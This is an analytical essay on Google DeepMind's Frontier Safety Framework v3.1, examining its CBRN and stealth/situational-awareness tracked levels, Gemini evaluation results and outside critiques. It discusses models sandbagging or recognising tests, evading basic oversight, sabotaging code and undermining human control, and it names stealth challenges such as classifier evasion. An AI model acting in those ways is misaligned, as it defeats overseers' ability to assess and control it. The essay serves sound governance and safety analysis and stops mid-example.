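Finally, the company would consider whether to give governments information about the model, its test results and the plans for mitigating the risk. The condition for this is an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which is ambiguous. If it means the risk before safeguards, Model D probably qualifies. If it means the risk that remains after safeguards, the company would rarely have anything to report about a released model, because it wouldn't have approved the release of a model with such a risk.

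The nearest public equivalent of such a file is Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It gives about five pages to the assessment against the CBRN CCL and about one to the CBRN TCL. It also discusses whether the model noticed the CBRN tests or deliberately underperformed on them, and a separate chapter covers the strength of the safeguards against misuse. For loss of control, it gives about four pages to the TCL and about two to the CCLs. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that "proportionate" doesn't always mean less work at a TCL.

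### Weaker safeguards on rival models

In the misuse domains, Google DeepMind looks at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, so it may count a rival's weaker safeguards in favour of the release.

Suppose 100 people want help with a chemical attack this year, and a rival's model would help 60 of them. Google's model would help 10, all of whom could get the same help from the rival's model. Releasing Google's model would therefore make none of the 100 more dangerous. Withholding it would deprive ordinary users of a useful product, and the 60 could still get help from the rival's model.

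This reasoning causes a problem when more than one company uses it. Suppose Google relaxes its safeguards, so that its model would help 50 of the same 60 people. By the same calculation, its release still adds no risk. If the rival then considers strengthening its own safeguards, it can argue that the effort would achieve little because 50 of the 60 would turn to Google's model. Each company is right about its own release, yet 60 people can still get help that neither company wants to give them. Safeguards can therefore easily get weaker across the industry, but no company has much reason to strengthen them alone.

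Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework treats the comparison with rival models as only one of several considerations, and doesn't say that a rival's weakness is enough to justify a release. The comparison is a stronger argument when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies and the extra risk from releasing a similar model may stay small permanently. If the rival runs the model on its own servers, it could repair the safeguards next week, and Google's decision would then depend on an outdated comparison. Google could deal with this by reopening its assessment whenever the rival model improves or is withdrawn. Version 3.1 allows the company to update an assessment after release but doesn't require it to do so for this reason.

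The comparison will probably come up more often at TCLs than at CCLs. More rival models are likely to have reached a lower capability level, which makes it more likely that at least one of them has poor safeguards.

For misalignment, version 3.1 does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors to consider. That makes sense, because rivals' safeguards matter when an attacker can switch to another company's model, but a rival's badly behaved model does not make Google's own model safer. For the security of the weights, however, Google can cite how others protect similar models in every domain, including misalignment.

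### Who decides and who checks

Version 3.1 leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. Its governance section, one short paragraph, mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and objects that the company doesn't say who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

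Google may well have all of this written down internally, and a named committee could still approve everything it reviewed. But unless the committee is named, outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a release also answer for its commercial success. Frameworks can give more detail. For example, a sample framework that METR (2025) assembled, partly from California's law on frontier AI, has a structured process for deciding whether to go ahead with development, release or use.

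Google DeepMind involves outside experts only "as needed". The GovAI researcher points out that the framework doesn't specify when they would take part, what their role would be or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

Google's practice looks better than the text of its framework in this respect. The Argon report has a section on independent external testing for each of the three misuse domains, and The Indian Express quoted Google as saying that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. The part of the report that assesses the model against the stealth TCL and the AI research CCLs has no such section. Testing is also narrower than review, because an outside tester can find out what a model does or how easily its safeguards fail,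 but a reviewer is needed to judge whether those findings justify the release.

Companies can also fail to follow practices they have not firmly committed to, and sometimes even those they have. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a key safety report. Critics said this violated commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Version 3.1 does not commit Google to publishing the outcome of a review at either a TCL or a CCL. Google does publish model cards, but the framework would allow it to find that a model had reached a TCL and accept the risk without telling anyone outside the company.

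A remaining worry is that much depends on words such as "acceptable" and "adequate". Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Zvi sees a trend across developers towards holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. The three major developers' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complains that none of them will commit to anything.

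A fixed pass mark would also have problems. One based only on average results, for example, would not have reflected that some experts got usable help from Gemini 3.7 Flash at every stage of a scenario. A company can leave room for judgement and still limit its own freedom by writing down, before the tests, which results would make it refuse a release. Version 3.1 doesn't require this, even at a TCL, where the company has no safety case in which to explain its reasoning.

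## The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google DeepMind's definitions of the tracked capability level (TCL) and the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons both require that a model "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios". They differ only in the result of that uplift, so whether a model reaches the TCL or the CCL depends almost entirely on whether Google DeepMind judges the possible harm to be "significant" or "severe".

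| Part of the definition | CBRN TCL | CBRN CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "low to medium resourced actors" | The same |
| Where testers look for it | "reference scenarios" | The same |
| What it leads to | "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | A world without generative AI | The same |

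The wording about resources presumably covers individuals and small groups but not states with weapons programmes, which already employ experts.

The framework doesn't list the reference scenarios. For its 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, described in the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly add expected harm at a severe scale. That search would leave out smaller attacks, so the company would have needed new scenarios for the TCL.

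Uplift is measured against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the TCL even if other public models already offer the same help. The company considers rival models later, when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In practice, testers compare the model with web search, which is becoming a worse stand-in for a world without generative AI as search engines add AI-written answers. Unless testers switch these answers off, they will underestimate the model's uplift.

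### Where significant harm becomes severe

Google DeepMind doesn't define either word with a number. The choice between them matters because the company's duties are heavier at the CCL, where it needs a safety case. A company that wanted less work could classify a borderline attack as only significant, and nobody outside the company could show that the classification was wrong.

Other definitions do have numbers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model might contribute to such an incident is by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to Google DeepMind's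 baseline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold than California does. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that badly injured 200 people would count as catastrophic in California but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's threshold for "severe" harm could fall anywhere in this range or outside it. The company introduced TCLs less than four months after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it may have intended them partly to cover harms that count as catastrophic under the law but that it doesn't consider severe. The company doesn't give this reason in the framework, so this is only a guess.

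#### A calculation of expected harm

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the missing definition. The expected number of extra deaths in a year is the number of serious attempts, times the increase in each attempt's chance of success, times the number of deaths from a successful attack.

Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt some kind of attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.6% chance with an unmitigated model. The model therefore adds 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. The uplift is the same in every row below, and only the deadliness of the attack changes.

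| Deaths per successful attack | Expected extra deaths a year | More than 50 casualties (SB 53) | Thousands of casualties (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | No | No |
| 200 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 500 | Yes | Yes |

If Google DeepMind used California's number for "severe", the model in the middle row would be at the CCL and would need a safety case, but with OpenAI's number it would be at the TCL.

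The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because "severe scale" could refer to the size of each attack or to the total harm. Suppose 20,000 people a year attempt a small attack that kills five people when it succeeds, and the model again adds 0.5 percentage points to each person's chance of success. The model would then add 100 successful attacks and 500 deaths a year, the same total as in the last row of the table, although no single attack would come close to anyone's definition of severe. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting the casualties of a single incident. The TCL's wording refers to attacks of a certain size, so Google DeepMind probably means the CCL in the same way, but it could easily say so.

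The number of victims in a real attack also varies. An attack might kill 20 people in 95% of cases and 4,000 in the other 5%. The average is 219 deaths, and more than 90% of that comes from the rarer outcome. Someone judging by the typical case would call the harm significant, while someone judging by the worst case would call it severe. This variation makes biological weapons especially hard to classify, because an infection can spread far beyond the people first exposed, while the harm from a chemical is limited by the amount released.

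#### Stating the acceptable risk directly

A company could instead set a risk threshold, which limits how many percentage points the chance of a given amount of damage may rise. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

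Risk limits from older industries could serve as a starting point. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, has proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The unmitigated model in the middle row adds a risk of about 1 in 10 per year, which is 500 times that limit. To meet the limit, safeguards would have to prevent at least 499 of every 500 extra successes. The comparison is rough, because the British figure applies to a single industrial site rather than a product used worldwide, but it gives "acceptable" a concrete meaning that a red team could work towards.

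Google DeepMind can fairly reply that publishing a precise limit on probability would give a false impression of rigour, because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack or how likely each is to succeed. That objection is weaker against saying roughly how many casualties make an attack severe, which OpenAI has done in a few words without estimating any probabilities.

### How testers look for uplift

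Testers can't observe attacks, so they break each scenario into the stages an attacker would have to complete and look at how much the model helps with each. Google DeepMind calls this sequence a "harm journey".

The number of stages matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. In a hypothetical five-stage journey, a novice has a 50% chance at each of four stages and a 2% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing the journey is 0.5⁴ × 0.02, or 1 in 800. If a model raises the novice's chance at each of the four easier stages to 90%, the overall chance increases about tenfold but is still only 1.3%. It cannot exceed 2% unless the fifth stage also becomes easier. If the model also raises the chance at that stage to 20%, the overall chance rises to about 13%.

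So a model's average score across stages, whether high or low, may not show whether the one obstacle that still protects everybody remains. This is why testers ask whether a model can help at every stage.

**Knowledge tests** take the least effort to run. Testers give the model a fixed list of questions and count the correct answers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg point out that models quickly reach top scores on public biology benchmarks, and that it is unclear what the scores mean for real-world risk. A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide an attack, but a high score is much less informative.

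Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 82.1% on LABBench2, a test of practical biology research tasks, compared with 76.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the harder questions in BioMysteryBench, a test of reasoning about biological data, it scored 43.5%, up from 41.2%. Both benchmarks test ordinary science, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores whether either model was near a threshold.

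**Expert red teaming** tests more directly whether a model would help an attacker. Specialists act as attackers, try to get useful help from the model, and compare what they get with what they could find on the web. Unlike novices, they can spot plausible answers that would fail in practice.

But experts also differ from the people in the scenarios. They know what to ask and can correct a model's mistakes, so they may get more out of it than a novice could. They also need less help, so a model that would greatly improve a novice's chances may hardly improve theirs. These errors bias the result in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

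A human uplift trial gives a task to people who resemble the potential attackers, some working with the model and others without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes a trial that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial from the six other developers, including Google DeepMind.

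Trials of this size are imprecise. Suppose each group has nine people, and individual scores typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the group's average. If the group with the model scores 25 points higher, the 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from about 5 points to 45, so the model could barely help or help a great deal. The test also doesn't show whether someone who writes a good plan could carry it out.

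**Outside testers** can check whether the company's own staff missed something, and Google DeepMind used them for Gemini 4 Argon as well.

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a CBRN test might deliberately give worse answers, which could lead the company to place it below a level it had reached. Google DeepMind examined this possibility for Argon. Zvi reads the report as showing that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects its behaviour. The concern applies equally to the TCL and the CCL, so ruling out either level is slightly less reassuring than it used to be.

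### Results from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind had worried about this domain for some time before it created the TCL. In August 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The company judged in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios and stages to reach the alert threshold for the CCL.

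At the time, the CCL was worded differently: version 2.0 of the framework referred to a low-resourced actor and a substantial increase in the ability to cause a "mass casualty event". By the time the company assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, version 3.0 had changed this to uplift for actors with low to medium resources and harm at a severe scale. The two results are therefore not strictly comparable.

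Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new CCL. Google DeepMind found that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but that its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help the actors in question. The company assessed the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026 and again found that it had reached no CCL.

Google DeepMind introduced the TCL that April but did not report results for it right away. Its July model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), has no TCL result. The company relied on its February assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which predated the TCL, to conclude that Gemini 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL. It also strengthened the model's safeguards against CBRN misuse, but readers cannot tell from the card whether the model could contribute to significant harm.

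The August assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash covered both levels. At the TCL, Google DeepMind found the model highly capable in some theoretical areas but without the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the "priority harm journeys". At the CCL, expert red teamers found that the model gave only a modest uplift over the web alone, but some of them succeeded in both scenarios, so the model reached the alert threshold.

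The card doesn't report how many experts took part, what share succeeded, or what score would have counted as more than "modest". If two out of 40 experts completed both scenarios, the company might reasonably treat them as exceptions, but its conclusion would be harder to accept if 15 did, since a public model has many more than 40 users and some of them will be unusually good at getting help from it.

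It is also possible that Gemini 3.6 Flash would have reached the alert threshold if the company had tested it as thoroughly. The two models were released about three weeks apart and scored within a few points of each other on the public biology benchmarks. The company may have found the signal in August partly because its testing was more thorough then.

Google DeepMind later reported results for Gemini 4 Argon that differed by type of weapon. It could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL for biological weapons, but it ruled out with reasonable confidence that the model had reached the TCL for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

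| Model and date | CBRN CCL | CBRN TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Did not exist |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not reached | Did not exist |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not reached | Did not exist |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro | No result in the model card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Not reached, but alert threshold reached | Ruled out with reasonable confidence |
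| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Could not be ruled out for biological weapons | Ruled out with reasonable confidence for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The word "approaching" in the report's executive summary, which Zvi quotes, makes the biological result sound weaker, but the stronger reading is more plausible. Gemini 3.7 Flash had already crossed the alert threshold, so the result would add little new if "approaching" were meant literally. The company also describes "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models.

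The summary describes the danger as "informational uplift", meaning the model might supply knowledge an attacker lacks. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. In the five-stage example, such a model would help a lot with the stages that depend on knowledge and perhaps very little with the others. The danger then depends on whether knowledge was the main obstacle, which evaluators can't determine by assessing the model alone.

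#### What to do when a level can't be ruled out

Google DeepMind has rules for models that have reached a level and for models that haven't, but no separate rule for this result. The cautious solution is to treat the model as if it had reached the level.

According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

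Google DeepMind seems to have taken a similar approach. In the passage Zvi quotes, the company says it put mitigations in place in response to Argon's new capabilities. It also tested whether its safeguards cover CBRN misuse and how well they withstand jailbreaks in the chemical and biological domains. A safety case would need this kind of evidence, but no heading in the report's misuse chapters mentions one. The company may have written a safety case and kept it private, as the framework allows.

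An assessment that ends in "cannot rule out" is a sign that the tests have become too easy for the model. When models failed most of the questions, the company could easily rule out a level. Once a model answers them correctly, the company needs stronger evidence, such as a large trial with novices, to show that an attacker would still face other obstacles. Without that evidence, more and more models will end up in this category, whether or not they have reached the CCL.

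### Whether the TCL gave any warning

No Gemini model was reported to have reached the TCL before the biological CCL came into question, so the TCL gave no warning. In August 2026, Google DeepMind ruled out that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the TCL, and in September it considered this unlikely for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In October, it could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL. According to these results, Gemini models went from being unable to contribute to significant harm to possibly being able to contribute to severe harm.

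One explanation is that Argon was a big jump in capability. Zvi considers it clearly much stronger in essentially all ways than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's cheaper and faster line of models. If capability increases in large steps, a model can skip an intermediate level.

But this doesn't explain the August result, in which the same model was near the higher level and below the lower one. The results for Argon suggest a better explanation, which is that the company may be using the two levels for different weapons rather than for different sizes of attack with the same weapon. It discussed the CCL in connection with biological weapons and the TCL in connection with the other three kinds. This would fit the difference in scale, since an attack by a small group is most likely to grow out of control if it uses biological weapons.

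The wording for Gemini 3.7 Flash also suggests this. The model failed to complete the priority harm journeys at the TCL, while the experts had successes at the CCL. These findings would be hard to reconcile if both were about the same scenarios, but not if the TCL scenarios were about chemicals, for instance, and the CCL scenarios about biology.

If this is right, the TCL could not have given a warning about biology, because nobody was using it to assess biology. A model's skill with chemicals is some evidence of its general scientific ability, but not enough to predict when it will be able to help with a biological attack.

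The TCL's definition doesn't require this division. A biological attack that harmed a few dozen people without spreading would presumably count as significant but not severe. If the company had also tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on smaller biological attacks, it might have found that the model had already reached the TCL. The company would then have had to formally assess the remaining risk in August, and the public would have learned that Gemini models were getting close to a serious capability in biology.

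The alert threshold gave earlier warning. Deep Think crossed it 14 months before the Argon report, although under a different definition of the CCL, and in November the company found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the new one. The next published alert came with Gemini 3.7 Flash. According to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its card was last updated on 13 August 2026, 48 days before Google first released Argon to selected partners on 30 September.

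Seven weeks is a short time to prepare safeguards for a new kind of danger, and Argon had probably finished much of its training by mid-August. The alert was therefore more useful as confirmation that the existing work on safeguards was necessary. The company had begun that work by July, when it strengthened its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash before either the TCL or the latest alert could have required it to.

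People outside the company had less notice. On 16 July, Google DeepMind launched a programme to help governments and researchers prevent and respond to biological threats, and gave trusted partners more access to its models. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said that it would not launch a model reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations, and that no model had reached that point so far. She cited tests that Google runs throughout development.

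Her statement was probably accurate when she made it. The company may not yet have tested a version of Argon close to the final one, and in October it still said only that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the level. But anyone who relied on the interview would have had little reason to expect a change within three months. If the company had applied the TCL to biology, they could have learned from a result at that level that the company was already managing a smaller biological risk.

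## The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness

The other TCL concerns harm that a model might cause without any user asking for it. A model reaches this level when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional mitigations, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company attaches no test or score to this definition, so whether a model reaches the level depends largely on how the company interprets each part.

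### What the definition requires

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help reach a goal. Even a model with a harmless goal, such as finishing a long calculation, might work out that it will run out of computing time and look for more. Under the definition, situational awareness and stealth seem to count only if they come from this kind of reasoning. Most chatbots can name the company that made them, but that knowledge isn't dangerous unless they use it in a plan.

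Situational awareness requires a model to both discover and use details of its deployment, such as whether anyone reads its output, which tools it can reach, and whether its current task is a test. A model that noticed a program recording its actions but didn't change its behavior would have discovered a detail without using it.

For stealth, a model has to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". Google DeepMind doesn't list these, so they might include a manager who glances at one output in fifty or a program that reads every line. The phrase also makes this TCL a slight exception. The framework's other levels concern a model with no mitigations, but this one concerns what a model could do under ordinary supervision, because there must be some oversight for it to get around.

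The part about human control mentions no casualties or costs. A model that switched off a monitoring program for an afternoon would undermine human control to some extent without hurting anybody, but it might make later harm easier. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. This can happen even if the current model is not misaligned, because staff who rely too heavily on AI may let their own checks lapse.

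Doubt alone can put a model at this level, so a company that wants to place it lower has to show that the model is unable to undermine human control. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested nothing would have to treat any reasonably strong model as having reached the TCL. The CBRN TCL, by contrast, requires a positive finding of uplift.

This is a sensible standard for a risk that involves concealment, because if a model is good at hiding what it does, evaluators may never get clear proof of that ability.

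### From an exploratory level to a tracked one

Google DeepMind was testing for these abilities well before it created the TCL. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, lists the company's work under "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The institute noted that the tests covered models' capabilities but not their tendencies. Google DeepMind kept its two Instrumental Reasoning Levels when it began calling the domain "misalignment" in version 3.0.

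When Level 1 became the TCL, the only change in wording was that situational awareness went from the ability to "work out" details of the deployment setting to the ability to "discover" them. "Discover" might include looking details up as well as inferring them, but it's hard to think of a model that would meet only one of the two wordings.

The consequences of reaching the level changed much more, because the old levels had no conditions for accepting the risk. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that research on how to test for these abilities was still at an early stage. If Gemini 3 Pro had reached Level 1, the framework would not have specified what the company had to establish before releasing it, whereas a model at the TCL has to pass an acceptance test.

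### Arguing that a model is unable

The argument behind these tests comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026). The paper presents a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers hadn't intended.

In the safety case, the researchers argue that severe harm of this kind requires both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacks at least one of them. If both claims are true, the model can't cause such harm, whatever its inclinations.

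This means the company doesn't have to prove that a model has good intentions, which would be harder. The company also only has to show that the model is weak at either stealth or situational awareness, not both. By this argument, a model that knew everything about its own deployment could still be safe if it were bad at hiding its actions.

According to Google DeepMind's summary of the threat modelling, a model could do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The claim that it would need top human-level stealth to do this is based on a comparison with employees. According to Barrett and colleagues, Phuong's team reasoned that ordinary supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company from inside, so an AI under comparable supervision would need similar skill.

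The researchers built five challenges to test stealth and eleven to test situational awareness. Each stealth challenge gives the model a goal that its overseers would object to and tests whether it can reach that goal without raising suspicion. The situational awareness challenges test whether the model can reason about itself as a program in a particular environment and act on what it finds. One of them requires the model to notice that its own settings limit the length of its answers.

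The 2025 models passed two of the five stealth challenges and three of the eleven situational awareness challenges. A clear weakness in either ability would have been enough for the safety case, so it had some margin, at least if the tests were good and severe harm requires both abilities.

### What outside reviewers objected to

Barrett and colleagues examined both assumptions. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method for checking safety arguments about critical systems. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft.

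They praised the company for publishing the safety case and the tests, and found it unusually open about the safety case's structure and some of its weaknesses. But they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in its decision about deploying Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which a research paper would have difficulty meeting.

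Their strongest objection is that severe harm may not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both disasters happened without expert concealment, because people had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

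Google DeepMind could correctly point out that these were accidents, and that a saboteur also has to keep people from noticing what it is doing. But if a single accepted change can do the damage, the saboteur only has to escape notice until the change takes effect. That requires some stealth, but probably less than the most skilled humans have.

The two cases are a bigger problem for the TCL than for the safety case. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that, but it would be a fair example of the significant harm a TCL is supposed to capture. The TCL also requires only the ability to get around basic oversight. A model could therefore pass the 2025 safety case because it lacks top human-level stealth, yet still have enough stealth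 for the TCL.

The reviewers also had doubts about the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use, and their verdict on situational awareness was the same.

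One reason was that the stealth tests overlap, so five results give less information than five independent ones would. Another was that the situational awareness tests cover a narrow range of behaviour. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the AI" meant the model alone or a system with tools and a memory of earlier work, which might do better than the model did in the tests. And Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model performed as well as it could.

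They had similar trouble with the setting, because the safety case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The same ability is more dangerous in a model that can change software on billions of phones than in one that suggests experiments to a researcher.

The comparison with employees has problems. Companies can supervise employees partly because people work slowly and make different mistakes. Copies of a model work quickly, produce more than anyone can read and share the same faults, so if one copy finds a weakness, all of them may be able to exploit it. The reviewers add that human supervisors get tired of alerts and tend to trust automated systems too much.

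The reviewers' objection about time proved especially important. An assistant that understands its own tools and limits is more useful, so developers are working to increase situational awareness, even though the safety case relies on its absence. The reviewers wanted the company to state what behaviour would invalidate the argument. Phuong and colleagues had said that the argument would hold in the near future, but hadn't included such a condition.

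The reviewers doubt that tests of a model's behaviour can justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about how the company builds and supervises its systems. They point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators don't accept product tests alone. No AI developer meets that standard yet, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to Google DeepMind. Their doubt is still a reason to treat a result below the TCL as grounds for relying on the model a little more, but not as proof that it is harmless.

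### From four passes to fourteen

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed for Level 1, and therefore for Level 2.

The model did better than its Gemini 2.5 predecessors on two situational awareness challenges but much worse on one stealth challenge. The company doesn't explain the drop, which may have come from a change in how the model reasons or from the model not trying. A newer and generally stronger model can do worse on a particular test, so these scores shouldn't be treated as a smooth measure of progress.

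Google DeepMind ran 15 of the 16 challenges, leaving out one of the five stealth tests. The Gemini 3 Pro report mentions five stealth tests in its description of threat models but only four in its account of the methods and results, and it gives no reason for the omission. The Future of Life Institute lists the original five as cover your tracks, decision sabotage, strategic rule breaking, oversight pattern and classifier evasion. Google DeepMind discusses strategic rule breaking and oversight pattern in the later report, so the missing test is presumably one of the other three.

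Gemini 4 Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges in October 2026. If the set still had four stealth and eleven situational awareness challenges, Argon passed at least three on stealth and at least ten on situational awareness.

| Models | Situational awareness | Stealth | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 models in the original paper | 3 of 11 | 2 of 5 | Unable to cause severe harm covertly |
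| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | At least 10 of 11 | At least 3 of 4 | TCL could not be ruled out |

The inability argument depends on Argon being weak in at least one ability, and these tests no longer show such a weakness. Google therefore can't use them to show that Argon is unable to undermine human control at the company. The results also don't prove that Argon could do so, because Google's oversight is presumably better than that in a small artificial test.

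Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that the model was "approaching" the level. This is odder for this TCL than for the CCLs, because the TCL's definition already depends on what the company cannot rule out. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that an unmitigated Argon would significantly undermine human control, Argon has reached the TCL, and the company should know whether it can rule that out.

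The distinction may not matter much in practice. Google DeepMind explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies mitigations. It can withdraw the label after further analysis, as it did with the CBRN CCL label for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company seems to have treated Argon similarly, adding safeguards without declaring that the model had definitely reached the TCL.

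#### Which tests decide

Critics often complain that nobody outside the company can tell which results would put a model above a threshold like this one. Argon's score is so high that any reasonable pass mark would lead to the same classification, but a model that passed seven or eight challenges would be much harder to classify.

The total is also a poor guide by itself, because it adds two abilities that are dangerous only in combination. Model X passes all eleven situational awareness challenges and no stealth challenges, for a total of 11. Model Y passes four of each, for a total of 8. Under the inability argument, Model X is safer despite its higher total, because it can't hide anything. A rule with a separate limit for each ability would get this right.

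Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge and published normalised scores, but it didn't state in its account of these tests which score counts as a pass. In its cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro, one successful attempt was enough. If the company used that rule here, a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of passing a challenge. If it required success in half of the attempts, that model would almost certainly fail.

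There is a good case for a stricter rule in stealth tests than in cyber tests. A hacker can often try again after a failed attack, but a model that people catch 19 times out of 20 will probably lose its access long before it does much damage. The lenient rule suits cases where a single success could cause the harm, as with the software updates the reviewers described. The company could report the results under both rules without losing anything.

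Google DeepMind has reasons not to tie the TCL permanently to these challenges. It has published them, and models may learn about them in training. According to Zvi, Argon's training data run to March 2026, long after the tests became public, so a few of its 14 passes could partly reflect familiarity. That would overstate Argon's ability, though this error would at least make the company too cautious. A fixed list of tests would also become useless once every new model passed it, as Argon nearly has.

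In either case, vagueness makes the results harder for readers to interpret. Zvi complains that he often had no way to tell what the scores in the Argon report meant. The company could fix much of this for the TCL by publishing the pass rule and the result of each challenge for every model it tests, including those that stay below the level.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can also give a wrong result because the model knows that it is being tested. Zvi found this evaluation awareness to be much higher in Argon than in earlier models. It is a particular problem for this TCL because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness. A model that does this well shows some of the ability evaluators are looking for, and may use it to hide the rest.

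A hypothetical example shows how much less evaluators would then learn from a failed test. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous stealth abilities. A model with these abilities fails the test 10% of the time by bad luck, while a model without them fails 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the abilities falls from 20% to about 3%.

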